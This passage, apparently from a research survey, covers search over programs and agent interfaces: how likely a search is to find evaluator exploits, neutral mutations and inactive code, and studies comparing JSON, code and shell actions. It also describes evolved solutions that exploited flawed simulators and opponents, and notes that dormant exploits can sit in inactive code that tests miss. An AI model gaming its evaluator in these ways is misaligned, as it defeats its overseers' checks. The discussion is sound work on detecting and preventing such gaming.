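| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one exploit |
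|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

Trying a million candidates is not unusual, since a single program in AlphaEvolve's search mode can try that many. Making an exploit ten times rarer only lets the search try ten times as many candidates before the risk of finding the exploit is the same.

The formula can also underestimate the danger, because it doesn't account for partial credit. Suppose an exploit needs three particular changes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a new candidate. Getting all three at once would take about a billion attempts. But if each change raises the score by itself, selection will keep it while the search continues, and the whole exploit takes only about 3,000 attempts.

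The result also depends on when the search stops. A search that stops at the first acceptable answer will often return the honest solution if that solution is more common. An open-ended search continues, and if it later finds an exploit with a higher score, selection will favour the exploit even though the honest solution came first.

### Encodings that make good solutions common

A designer can choose an encoding that gives good solutions more genotypes. Klemm, Mehta and Stadler (2012) did this for three standard problems in *Landscape Encodings Enhance Optimization*. One was number partitioning, which means splitting a list of numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible.

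The obvious genotype assigns each number to group A or group B. For the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, there are 32 such genotypes. Only two give the two groups equal sums, and they are the same split (8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4) with the groups swapped.

In the new encoding, the genotype gives each number a label. The interpreter adds together any numbers that share a label, then repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which puts them in opposite groups. If all five labels are different, this procedure ends with a difference of 2. If only 8 and 7 share a label, the replacement step starts from 15, 6, 5 and 4 and ends with 0. Of the 3,125 genotypes possible with five labels, 740 lead to the perfect split, so the frequency of the best solution rises from about 6% to 24%.

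The effect was much larger on bigger problems. Good solutions became several orders of magnitude more common, and the gain for the very best solution seemed to grow exponentially with problem size. For number partitioning, choosing genotypes at random from the new encoding worked better than improving one step by step, so the higher frequency of good solutions was enough to explain the improvement. For the other two problems, planning a tour of cities and dividing a network, step-by-step improvement did better than random choice. The new encodings had also made it easier to reach better solutions to these problems through small changes.

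Klemm, Mehta and Stadler (2018), in *Cover-Encodings of Fitness Landscapes*, point out that adding extra genotypes at random brought no improvement in earlier experiments. To give better solutions more genotypes, the encoding has to depend on the cost function. In their general scheme, each genotype stands for a restricted version of the problem, which a quick approximate method solves. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting landscape has no local optima that trap the search. The proof assumes that each restricted problem is solved perfectly, but a practical method can only approximate this.

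In number partitioning, the score measures exactly what the user wants. In tasks where it doesn't, an encoding designed around the score may make high-scoring exploits more common as well as good solutions.

### How a language model changes the odds

F_p is a poor guide when a language model writes the changes, because the model doesn't sample evenly from all possible programs. A better guide is how likely the model is to write a program with a given behaviour in response to a given prompt. Correct sorting functions are extremely rare among random strings of Python, but a model can often write one at the first attempt because its training data contained many. This familiarity may favour honest solutions over strange exploits, much as training on human patches did for Prophet, but it could also favour exploits that are familiar shortcuts.

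A preference for familiar code can also make a search repetitive. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to mutate a program, then mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps. They kept every valid program regardless of how well it worked, so selection played no part. The programs, written in a small language, controlled an agent on a grid. To measure structural changes, the researchers reduced each program to a skeleton that kept its `IF` and `WHILE` statements but replaced details such as `TURN_LEFT` with a general label.

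The researchers ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 different wordings of the request and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a skeleton that had already appeared. The median chain contained only about 10 different skeletons. Classical subtree mutation, which replaces a random part of a program with a randomly generated part, produced about 143 per chain from the same starting programs.

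The number of skeletons in a chain depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Chains averaged 1.7 skeletons when the prompt asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when it asked for "exploratory modifications", about as many as with classical mutation. Even prompts that looked similar could give very different results. The number also varied across the seven models tested, from as few as one skeleton in a chain with Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 with GPT-5 Mini with reasoning. The comparison between models is weaker evidence, since Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt.

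They studied a single small language and didn't measure what the programs did. Two programs with the same skeleton can behave quite differently, such as when one turns left at a wall and the other turns right. Selection, or a prompt that includes several earlier programs, might also lead a model away from the programs it usually writes. But some repetition remains in full program search, where Pelleriti and colleagues found that models often rewrote lines they had already deleted.

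The formula for rare exploits assumes that each rewrite is an independent draw. If a thousand rewrites from one model and one prompt keep returning to the same ten structures, the formula can greatly overstate the chance of finding a rare exploit or a rare honest solution. Finding no exploits with one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, because a new model or a reworded prompt may readily produce an exploit that the old one almost never wrote.

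## What mutations with no visible effect do for a search

A search can change a program many times without changing what it does. In the small language that Hu and colleagues studied, 73.8% of random single mutations left the program computing the same function. These neutral mutations can't raise a score, but they change the genotype that the next mutation acts on, so that mutation may produce a behaviour that was previously several changes away. Researchers have argued for more than two decades about how much this helps.

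### Neutral networks

Under the stricter of two common definitions, a neutral network is a set of genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by single mutations. Poli and Galván-López (2007), in *On the Effects of Bit-Wise Neutrality on Fitness Distance Correlation*, note that other researchers require only equal fitness. Under this looser definition, programs that behave differently but score the same can belong to one network.

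Different genotypes on a network have different neighbours, so a search that wanders along it can reach more behaviours than one that stays put. The review by Srivastava and colleagues gives a simple formula for the benefit. Suppose that single mutations from a network lead to ε other phenotypes, and that every phenotype has a random fitness. The network is a local peak only if its own fitness is the highest of these ε + 1 values, which has probability

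1 / (ε + 1).

A network that borders four other phenotypes is a peak 20% of the time, and one that borders 99 is a peak 1% of the time.

A search can still take too long to find its way off a neutral network. In the Biomorphs model of developing shapes, 32% of simulated searches were still running after a million steps, and the other 68% stopped at a local peak. Hu and colleagues also saw long chains of neutral mutations before their searches reached a "portal," their term for a genotype one mutation away from a better score.

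### Switching on an inactive branch

A four-line program in Hu and colleagues' language shows how mutations with no visible effect can become useful. R1, R2 and R3 hold the inputs, R4 is a scratch register, and the final value of R0 is the output.

```
1   R4 = R2 AND R3
2   R0 = R2 AND R3
3   R4 = R4 AND R0
4   R0 = R1 AND R1
```

Line 4 overwrites R0 with R1, so the first three lines have no effect on the output. If the task is to return TRUE when R1 is TRUE and exactly one of R2 and R3 is TRUE, the program is right for six of the eight input combinations.

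A mutation now changes the AND in line 1 to NAND ("not both"), and a later one changes the AND in line 2 to OR ("at least one"). The program still returns R1, but line 3 now computes whether exactly one of R2 and R3 is TRUE. If one more mutation makes line 4 read R4 instead of its second R1, the program solves the task.

| State of the hidden lines | Score now | Score if line 4 reads R4 |
|---|---|---|
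| As written above | 6 | 5 |
| NAND in line 1 | 6 | 6 |
| NAND in line 1, OR in line 2 | 6 | 8 |

The mutation to line 4 is the same in each row, but it does harm at the start and solves the task at the end. Nothing guides the hidden lines towards the useful version, though. Selection doesn't favour any of the three programs over the others, so the next mutation may undo a helpful change as easily as add to it.

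Cartesian genetic programming, a method that represents programs as networks of nodes, relies heavily on this effect. Each node applies an operation to the program's inputs or to the results of earlier nodes. According to *CGP++* (2024), the interpreter traces the connections backwards from the output, so it skips inactive nodes, which the output doesn't depend on. The search usually keeps one parent and makes a few mutated children, often four. A child can replace its parent if it scores equally well, which lets changes in the inactive nodes build up.

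### Changing how a search explores

Toussaint and Igel (2002) argue in *Neutrality* that neutral mutations also let a search adjust how it explores. Two genotypes with the same phenotype can produce quite different mutants, so moving from one to the other can change what the search tries next without lowering fitness.

Toussaint and Igel's biological example uses the genetic code, in which triplets of letters stand for amino acids. CGA and AGA both stand for arginine, and a single mutation turns one into the other. Four of the nine possible single mutations of CGA still give arginine, compared with two of the nine for AGA. The silent change from CGA to AGA therefore raises from 5/9 to 7/9 the chance that the next mutation in that triplet alters the protein. They cite a study which found that HIV tends to use stable triplets at some positions and changeable ones at others, perhaps because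 changes at the latter help it escape the immune system.

Inactive code can similarly change how often mutations reach active code. If each child of a 100-line program with 10 active lines gets one random change, one child in ten has a change in its active code. If the program loses 80 of its inactive lines, the proportion rises to one in two, although the nominal mutation rate is still one change per child.

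Toussaint and Igel also ran a search that stored step sizes in each genotype alongside the candidate solution. These control how far mutations move the solution but don't affect its score. On a 100-dimensional test problem, averaged over 50 runs, this search did considerably better than one with a fixed step size, even when the fixed size equaled the adaptive search's average. This is good evidence for letting a search tune its mutations, but weaker evidence that inactive code helps, because the designer included the step sizes on purpose and no later mutation can turn them into working code.

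Poli and Galván-López describe a later proof by Toussaint that neutral changes have no influence on which behaviours evolve if all the genotypes for a phenotype produce the same mix of mutants. For example, flipping an extra bit that the interpreter never reads has no influence. In program search, Python ignores comments, but a language model reads them when it rewrites the program, so changing a comment may well affect the next edit.

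### The dispute over twelve-bit parity

Much of the early evidence for neutrality came from digital circuits. In *The Advantages of Landscape Neutrality in Digital Circuit Evolution*, Vassilev and Miller (2000) evolved circuits that multiply two three-bit numbers and argued that neutrality helped. In a companion paper, *Embedding Landscape Neutrality to Build a Bridge from the Conventional*, they started from a conventional multiplier and let the search drift through circuits that worked equally well. The search found a correct circuit with 23 gates, 23% fewer than the best conventional design known at the time.

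The main dispute concerns the hardest parity problem in *Finding Needles in Haystacks Is Not Hard with Neutrality* (Yu and Miller, 2002). The paper added neutral networks to four problems and reported higher success rates in most cases. The task in the parity problem was to decide whether the number of TRUE inputs among twelve is odd or even, using only EQ, an operator that returns TRUE when its two inputs match. The best setting solved it in just over 55% of runs, each limited to about 40,000 candidates. Random sampling of the same kind of genotype found no solutions.

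Collins (2006), in *Finding needles in haystacks is harder with neutrality*, compared this result with the number of solutions that exist. Because repeated inputs cancel in pairs, a formula solves the problem only if each of the twelve inputs appears an odd number of times. Among all formulas with up to 100 operators, 0.003756% are solutions. The chance that 40,000 evenly drawn formulas include at least one is therefore

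1 − (1 − 0.00003756)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.778.

Collins also tested a simple random sampler whose formulas had no inactive parts. It found a solution about once in every 5,000 attempts.

| Method | Chance of success in 40,000 candidates |
|---|---|
| Cartesian genetic programming, best result reported by Yu and Miller | about 55% |
| Even sampling of all formulas | 77.8% |
| Random sampling without inactive code | 99.97% |

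The inactive nodes hurt the search because they made its formulas too short. A solution needs at least 11 operators, but in programs with 100 nodes, most often about 10 were active. When Collins increased the total to 1,000 nodes, the most common number of active nodes rose to 48 and the search succeeded considerably more often.

The sampler without inactive code also happened to benefit from how it chose formula lengths. About 92% of all formulas with up to 100 operators have exactly 100, and these contain 101 inputs. Twelve odd numbers can't add up to 101, so none of these formulas is a solution. Sampling all formulas uniformly wastes most attempts on them, while Collins's sampler tried all lengths about equally often.

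Collins's results undermine the parity problem as evidence that neutrality helps, but they don't show that neutrality is useless on other problems. Every wrong answer to the parity problem gets the same score, so hidden changes have no partial progress to build on. Collins suggested that the preference for short formulas might help on problems where a search can find and combine small useful pieces, but did not test the idea.

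Yu and Miller (2006), in *Through the Interaction of Neutral and Adaptive Mutations*, defended their approach with further experiments in which neutrality led to better solutions sooner. They conceded that the benefits depend on how a system implements neutrality, and warned against general claims for or against it. Turner and Miller (2015), in *Neutral genetic drift*, again concluded that drift can strongly help a search escape local optima. *Evolving Graphs with Semantic Neutral Drift* (2018) cites an experiment that separated drift in inactive code from neutral changes to active code. In that experiment, drift in inactive code brought an additional benefit.

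### Why reviewers found no consensus

The number of evaluations wasted on neutral mutations varies from system to system. At the rate Hu and colleagues measured, about three out of four mutants repeat their parent's behaviour, so a search that evaluates every mutant wastes most of its evaluations. Some systems can avoid much of this waste. Galván (2021) points out in *Neuroevolution in Deep Learning* that a search can skip evaluating a candidate if the mutation is known to be neutral, which matters when each evaluation means training a neural network. A Cartesian system can detect a change to an inactive node, but a neutral change to active code may be hard to detect without running the program.

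When many genotypes produce the same phenotype, crossover, which makes a child by combining parts of two parents, can also suffer. Suppose the task is to split four items into two groups. AABB and BBAA describe the same split with the labels swapped, but a child that takes the first half of one and the second half of the other is AAAA, which puts everything in one group. With ten groups, each split has up to 3,628,800 labellings. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2008), in *A Mathematical Unification of Geometric Crossovers Defined on Phenotype Space*, call the resulting loss of search power severe. To counter this, they relabel one parent to match the other as closely as possible before combining them.

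The selection method matters too. Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2017) evolved digital circuits, where neutral mutations are common, and found that searches with a single parent did far better than searches that kept a population of competing parents. Competition within the population favoured circuits whose behaviour survived mutation unchanged, and these were simple circuits that were hard to break but also hard to improve.

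Studies of even the same encoding have reached different conclusions. Poli and Galván-López describe work by Shackleton, Ebner and colleagues in which an encoding based on random Boolean networks helped a search find more new phenotypes. Knowles and Watson then tested the encoding on three problems and found that fitness improved faster without it. Both results can be true, because a search may find many new phenotypes that are no fitter than the ones it already had.

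Poli and Galván-López blame such contradictions partly on differing definitions and on the many ways researchers add neutrality to a system. They also criticise studies that compare only final performance, because adding neutrality changes other features of the search. In the parity dispute, for example, the inactive nodes also changed the lengths of the formulas. Galván concludes that whether neutrality helps depends on the kind of problem, representation and operator. The 2024 paper *Analysing the Influence of Reorder Strategies for Cartesian Genetic Programming* still says only that inactive nodes "may" improve the search.

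### How much inactive code programs carry

In Collins's experiments, about 90% of the nodes in a typical 100-node program were inactive, as were about 95% in a typical 1,000-node program. Those searches had no partial scores to follow, so programs found by a search that improves step by step might use more of their nodes.

In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) measured inactive code in programs written as trees of arithmetic operations. They evolved populations of 100 trees for 100 generations to predict values in five real datasets, with no limit on tree depth. To find the inactive code, they recorded the output of every subtree on the training data and replaced larger subtrees with smaller ones that gave the same outputs. For example, 3 × x can replace x + x + x, and 0 can replace any expression multiplied by 0.

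This exact simplification made the trees two to three times smaller on average. Banzhaf and Bakurov also report reductions of ten to twentyfold, but these come from an approximate version that replaces subtrees with others whose outputs are similar. The approximation often changed what a tree predicted. It improved the average tree in the population but made the best ones worse, and in one example it reduced a tree to a single node of little use. The larger reductions therefore removed a lot of code that affected predictions, and two- to threefold is the better estimate of how much code was inactive.

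One explanation for this growth is that most changes to working code make it worse, so a program with plenty of inactive code is more likely to have offspring that work as well as it does. Inactive code also makes improvements rarer. Another explanation is that there are more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour, so a search that has stopped improving tends to drift towards longer ones.

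### What tests can miss

Inactive code doesn't affect a program's test results, but it can change what the program does after the next mutation. The three programs in the earlier example give the same output for all eight possible inputs, so no test of their behaviour can distinguish them, yet the same change to line 4 produces three different results. If an inactive branch contained code that exploited a flaw in the evaluator, even tests of every possible input would miss it. One mutation could activate that code, and selection would then favour it. This is an inference from how neutral mutations work, since none of these studies looked for exploits in inactive code.

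Random drift is unlikely to assemble a complicated exploit, because selection can't preserve the parts while they have no visible effect. Code that used to run seems a more likely source. If an edit disconnects a function that exploited the evaluator but leaves it in the file, restoring one call may be enough to bring the exploit back.

A search can also move from an honest solution to an exploit without any hidden code, if it accepts changes that leave the score the same. In the robot simulator with the missing walls, U R D is an honest tour that scores 4. Changing the last letter gives U R U, which also scores 4 but takes the robot off the floor. This step is neutral in a search that tracks only scores.

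Testing a program's possible mutants as well as the program itself would catch some of these problems. In Hu and colleagues' programming language, a six-line program has only 72 mutants that differ in one register or operator, so a researcher could test them all. Testing every mutant is impossible when a language model can replace whole blocks of code in one edit.

### Removing inactive code

A designer could strip inactive code from the finished program. Removing code that can never run doesn't affect behaviour, and it leaves less for a reviewer to read. Removing code that had no effect during testing is riskier. Banzhaf and Bakurov's exact method evaluates subtrees by their outputs on the training data, so it could delete a branch that matters only for an unusual input, such as a dormant exploit or a check that prevents a crash.

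Stripping inactive code throughout the search, or forbidding it from the start, would prevent mutations from reconnecting old branches. It could also save memory and reduce the computation needed for crude tests of nearby mutants. But the search would lose any benefit from drift in those branches. That benefit could be substantial for circuits and negligible or even negative for problems like parity. The active code would still have neutral mutations, and some of its neighbours could still be exploits.

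In program search, the gain may be smaller because language models often write deleted lines again, as Pelleriti and colleagues found.

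## How the form of an agent's actions changes what it can solve

A language-model agent issues an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. The language it writes its actions in affects how much it can do in one step. Researchers have compared these languages by how many tasks agents solve and how much the runs cost. The comparisons measure capability, not how often agents exploit a flaw in the scoring.

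### Four kinds of action language

In a structured tool call, the agent names one tool and fills in its arguments, usually in JSON, a text format for labelled data. The designer supplies the tools and a schema listing each tool's arguments. The agent can instead write a program, usually in Python, that calls the same tools as functions. With unrestricted shell access, it can type any command. In a fourth form, used for editing software, the agent names part of a program, such as a function, and says what to replace, insert or delete.

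Suppose that five files, `jan.txt` to `may.txt`, each contain a line such as `total: 120` somewhere among other text, and the task is to add up the totals. With structured calls, the agent begins like this:

```
{"tool": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "jan.txt"}}
```

It needs four more calls, which many systems let it make at the same time. The text of all five files then goes into the prompt, and the model has to pick out the numbers and add them itself or pass them to a calculator tool. In code, the whole task is one action:

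```
total = 0
for month in ["jan", "feb", "mar", "apr", "may"]:
    for line in read_file(month + ".txt").splitlines():
        if line.startswith("total:"):
            total += int(line.split(":")[1])
print(total)
```

The loop repeats the call, the variable `total` keeps the running sum, and the output of `read_file` goes straight into the next step. Only the final number returns to the model. With 500 files, the program would hardly change, but the agent using structured calls would need to make 500 calls. A one-line shell command can do the same job. Structured edits don't help here because text files have no functions to name.

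Code also has a weakness. If `apr.txt` contains `Total:` with a capital T, the program leaves out April and prints a wrong answer without an error message. A model that reads the file itself would probably notice.

### What a schema can check

The system can check a structured call before running it and reject it if, for example, it lacks a path. It can also use constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing text that would break the required format. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), constrained decoding raised one small model's accuracy at choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1% by eliminating format errors.

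A valid call can still name the wrong file. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a schema changed accuracy by 0.0 points for models whose calls were already valid. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026), a pilot with one model, found that schemas reduced format errors but that the model completed no tasks with or without them.

Constraints can also make answers worse. In tests of small models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that a strict schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share that were both correct and usable stayed about the same, because many of the correct answers written without the schema were in a broken format. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a model allowed to write only tool names can't decline to use a tool.

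### CodeAct

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, which uses Python as a general action language for agents. Earlier systems that used model-written code to control robots or game characters usually relied on a fixed set of control commands and struggled to adjust to feedback. A CodeAct agent sees the output or error message from each piece of code before it writes the next.

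Wang and colleagues compared code, JSON and a simple text format for actions, using 17 models. They first tested single tool calls, where loops and variables don't help. For most models, code still did about as well as the other formats or better. They attribute this to the large amount of code in the training data.

They then wrote 82 tasks that usually require several tools and gave the agents up to ten turns for each. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed 2.1 fewer turns on average with code than with text. Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the 17 models. Weaker models gained less consistently. The best open-source model solved 15.9% with JSON and 13.4% with code, so a more expressive language did little to help a model that couldn't plan the task.

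### Code and JSON with newer models

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models released between late 2024 and July 2026. It used 309 items from BFCL v4, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. The functions were stand-ins that only returned the arguments they were given, so the test measured how well models write calls, not whether they can complete a task.

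Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, yet it averaged slightly lower across all 14, at 77.0% against 78.6%. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini) account for the difference. They wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed a real line break, so their multi-line scripts crashed, and each scored 20 to 27 points lower with code than with JSON. Without these three, code averages 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

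Code had a clear advantage when a task needed very many separate calls. Claude Sonnet 5 always made all the required calls with code. With JSON, it made them all when there were up to 70, but never when there were 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 calls with JSON, so this isn't a limit of JSON in general.

On chains of calls, where each call depends on the result of the last, code was faster than JSON for 13 of the 14 models. It was more accurate for six models, less accurate for seven and equally accurate for one. The test had only 52 chains, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

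When asked questions such as which countries have the largest populations, some models answered from memory without calling the tools, and the scorer accepted the answers. Patel and colleagues treated this as a measurement problem, though it resembles an exploit, and based their main results on whether the models had called the tools.

### Complete tasks in a simulated office

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested whether code helps agents complete whole tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. Rai built a simulated workplace with 42 tools for things like billing, calendars and server logs, and checked its state after each run. Rai fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before running the final 119 tasks.

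In "code mode", the agent searched for the tools it needed and wrote a script that called them. In the plain version, the prompt described all 42 tools and the agent called them with JSON. Rai also ran code mode without the notes on what each tool returns.

| Model | Plain calls | Code mode | Code mode without return notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
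| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Success rose clearly for Qwen and Nemotron, while Gemma's gain was small enough to be chance. Without the return notes, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse than with plain calls. An agent writing a script has to assume the form of each result before the script runs. The program that adds up the totals would crash if `read_file` returned a labelled record instead of plain text. An agent making one call at a time sees each result before deciding what to do next.

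In the main comparison, the code-mode agents also searched for their tools, so the form of action was not the only difference. Rai therefore ran both versions with another model choosing a short list of tools in advance. Code again had the higher success rate for all three models (for Qwen, 98.3% against 82.4%). But the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. When this is taken into account, code's advantage on Rai's combined measure of success, tokens and time is statistically clear only for Qwen.

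Code mode used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than plain calls. For Qwen, one attempt with plain calls cost about as much as six in code mode. A search with a fixed budget could use the savings to try more candidates.

### Taking away everything except code

Savings don't always come with better results. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with three sets of tools: the agent's normal set, a shell with tools for reading and searching files, and a single tool for running Python and Bash. The tests covered 93 computation tasks, such as processing data into a results file, and 100 software repairs from SWE-bench, with three runs of each.

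The table compares the single tool with whichever of the other two sets was cheaper.

| Task type | Agent | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Software repair | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Software repair | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate was statistically significant. All three tool sets let the agents run code, so the experiment shows the effect of removing the other tools, not the benefit of being able to run code.

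On repairs, Codex saved money by putting several look-ups in one script and printing only what it needed. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit instead of using its editing tool, and produced 40% more output tokens. Its extra cost was 14.4% overall but 4.1% on the repairs it could usually solve with any of the three sets, so much of the extra money went on failed attempts.

### Edits addressed to parts of a program

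Many coding agents change a file by quoting an existing passage and giving its replacement, as AlphaEvolve does. The edit fails if the model gets a space wrong or the passage appears twice. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents refer to parts of a program by name instead. An agent can ask to read `SQLDeleteCompiler.as_sql`, for example, and then send a new version of that function. The system finds the function, fixes the indentation and rejects any edit that would leave the file with a syntax error.

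Kim and colleagues tested this on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Solved with text edits | Solved with CODESTRUCT | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | −32.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | +40.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% | −12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | −17.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | −38.1% |

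GPT-5's gain of six tasks out of 500 could be chance, but GPT-5-nano's is far too large for that. With text edits, GPT-5-nano ended 233 runs without changing the code, compared with 36 under CODESTRUCT. It made 20% more failed edits under CODESTRUCT because it kept attempting edits instead of ending the run, which also explains its higher cost. Qwen3-8B also produced more patches but solved no more tasks, probably because it couldn't identify what to change.

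Reading code by name mattered more than editing it by name. Qwen3-32B solved 16.0% of the tasks with both tools, 12.8% without the editing tool and 8.2% without the reading tool. The logs show that agents still used shell commands and text replacement alongside CODESTRUCT, so these results show the value of adding a structured language, but not how agents would perform with that language alone.

### When a narrower or wider interface works better

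If two interfaces give an agent nearly the same powers, the choice between them has little effect on how many tasks it solves. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six such interfaces over 11,700 attempts at software repairs and found similar solve rates. But agents that could write only Python took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens than agents with only a shell.

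Adding simple tools to the shell for searching, viewing and editing files made success more consistent. For the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, the chance of solving a task nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. The stronger models gained only one to three percentage points. Structured tools probably help weaker models most because they leave less room for small mistakes.

The best interface also depends on what the model is used to. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a Mistral model did much better on SWE-bench with a full set of tools than with a shell alone. In about a third of its shell-only runs, it never edited a file. But on Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, it did better with only the shell.

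Step-by-step calls have an advantage when the agent must interpret one result before choosing the next action. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that such calls suited tasks like judging which documents are relevant. Code worked better for fixed sequences and for many independent calls, where the agent can plan all the steps in advance.

The largest gains from a wider interface came when it gave the agent new powers. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared a fixed catalogue of tools with free shell access on office work. They also tested programs that could call only the tools in the catalogue. These are the average scores on 174 tasks in a simulated software company:

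| Model | Structured calls | Programs limited to the catalogue | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% |

Most of the shell's advantage probably came from the other software and services it could reach, because the limited programs also had loops and variables but didn't come close to the shell. But the researchers had to write the 60-tool catalogue themselves, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. On 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, the shell led structured calls by only 5 to 7 points.

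The shell also used fewer tokens than structured calls throughout. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where a company can isolate the machine that runs the commands. Where security rules require a fixed list of tools, they recommend programs limited to a catalogue, though this restriction lowered GPT-5.5's score on the software-company tasks by 22 points in their tests.

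## Evolved solutions that exploited simulators and encodings

Evolutionary searches exploited flaws in their test systems long before language models could run shell commands. The candidate solutions were network weights, body plans or bit strings. Like the grid robot in the simulator without walls, they could exploit a flaw without access to files or other programs.

Lehman and colleagues collected many such cases, mostly from the researchers who ran the experiments. In some, the encoding let a candidate specify something the rest of the system couldn't handle. In others, the simulator simulated the physics incorrectly, or the candidate relied on an overlooked property of a chip or a rule engine.

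### Encodings that allowed extreme candidates

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin held a competition in five-in-a-row, a game like noughts and crosses, on an infinitely large board. Most entries searched through possible moves, but one was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and gave the position of its next move as output.

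The network's output units used an exponential function so they could represent a wide range of positions. If a unit computes eᶻ, z = 2 gives a coordinate of about 7 and z = 10 gives about 22,000. A fairly small change in the weights could therefore shift a move by thousands of squares.

The search found that making such a move immediately won many games. The other players enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A program that stored every square out to (22,000, 22,000) would need 484 million entries, far more than most computers could hold in 1997.

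The evaluator counted these games as wins. Restricting the network to squares near existing pieces would have worked well here, because it would have lost little in ordinary play. But the opponents would still have had the memory problem, and any other player that could choose a distant square could have exploited it. If the opponents had stored only the occupied squares, the distant move would have been harmless.

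In another case, a robot's size affected how accurately the simulator ran. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots built from small cubes, or voxels, usually in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. The genotype was a network of mathematical functions that determined whether each grid position held a voxel and which of four materials it used. Two materials swelled and shrank at opposite times, like muscles, and the other two were passive. The score was how far the robot's centre of mass moved in ten cycles.

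One robot simulator calculated motion in short time steps. According to Lehman and colleagues, it saved computing time by assuming that robots with fewer cells were more stable and could be simulated with longer time steps. The search produced robots with only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, adding energy that had no physical source, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

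As a rough example of why the length of the step matters, suppose a cell falls at 1 metre per second and the simulator pushes it out of the ground as a spring would. With a 1-millisecond step, the cell can sink 1 millimetre before the simulator pushes back, and with a 10-millisecond step it can sink 10 millimetres. A spring's energy grows with the square of its compression, so the longer step can add up to 100 times as much energy.

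The researchers raised the minimum size of a robot, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Only the new minimum size limited which robots the search could generate.

A reasonable-looking score can also push a search towards this kind of flaw. In one experiment, Cheney and colleagues lowered a robot's score for each voxel it used, to imitate the effort of carrying weight. A robot that filled 400 of the 1,000 positions was credited with 60% of the distance it travelled. Under the faulty time-step rule, this penalty would have given small robots a second advantage.

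### Errors in simulated physics

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the neural networks that moved them. He scored swimmers on their speed through simulated water. The first version of the simulator used Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate motion step by step. It worked well for ordinary movements, but errors could build up during fast movements. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors moved them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

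A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Suppose the weight is 1 kilogram, the spring's stiffness is 400 newtons per metre, and someone pulls the weight 0.1 metres to one side and lets go. Without friction, a real weight would swing about three times a second forever, with a constant energy of 2 joules. Euler's method calculates each new position and velocity from the old ones:

new x = x + h × v

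new v = v − h × ω² × x

Here h is the time step, 0.01 seconds, and ω is 20 radians per second, which measures how fast the weight swings. These are the first three steps:

| Step | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.100 | −0.400 | 2.080 |
| 2 | 0.096 | −0.800 | 2.163 |
| 3 | 0.088 | −1.184 | 2.250 |

In the first step, the weight gains speed but stays where it is. It therefore gains energy of motion while the spring loses none. Every later step also adds energy, and the total always grows by the same factor:

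new energy = old energy × (1 + h²ω²)

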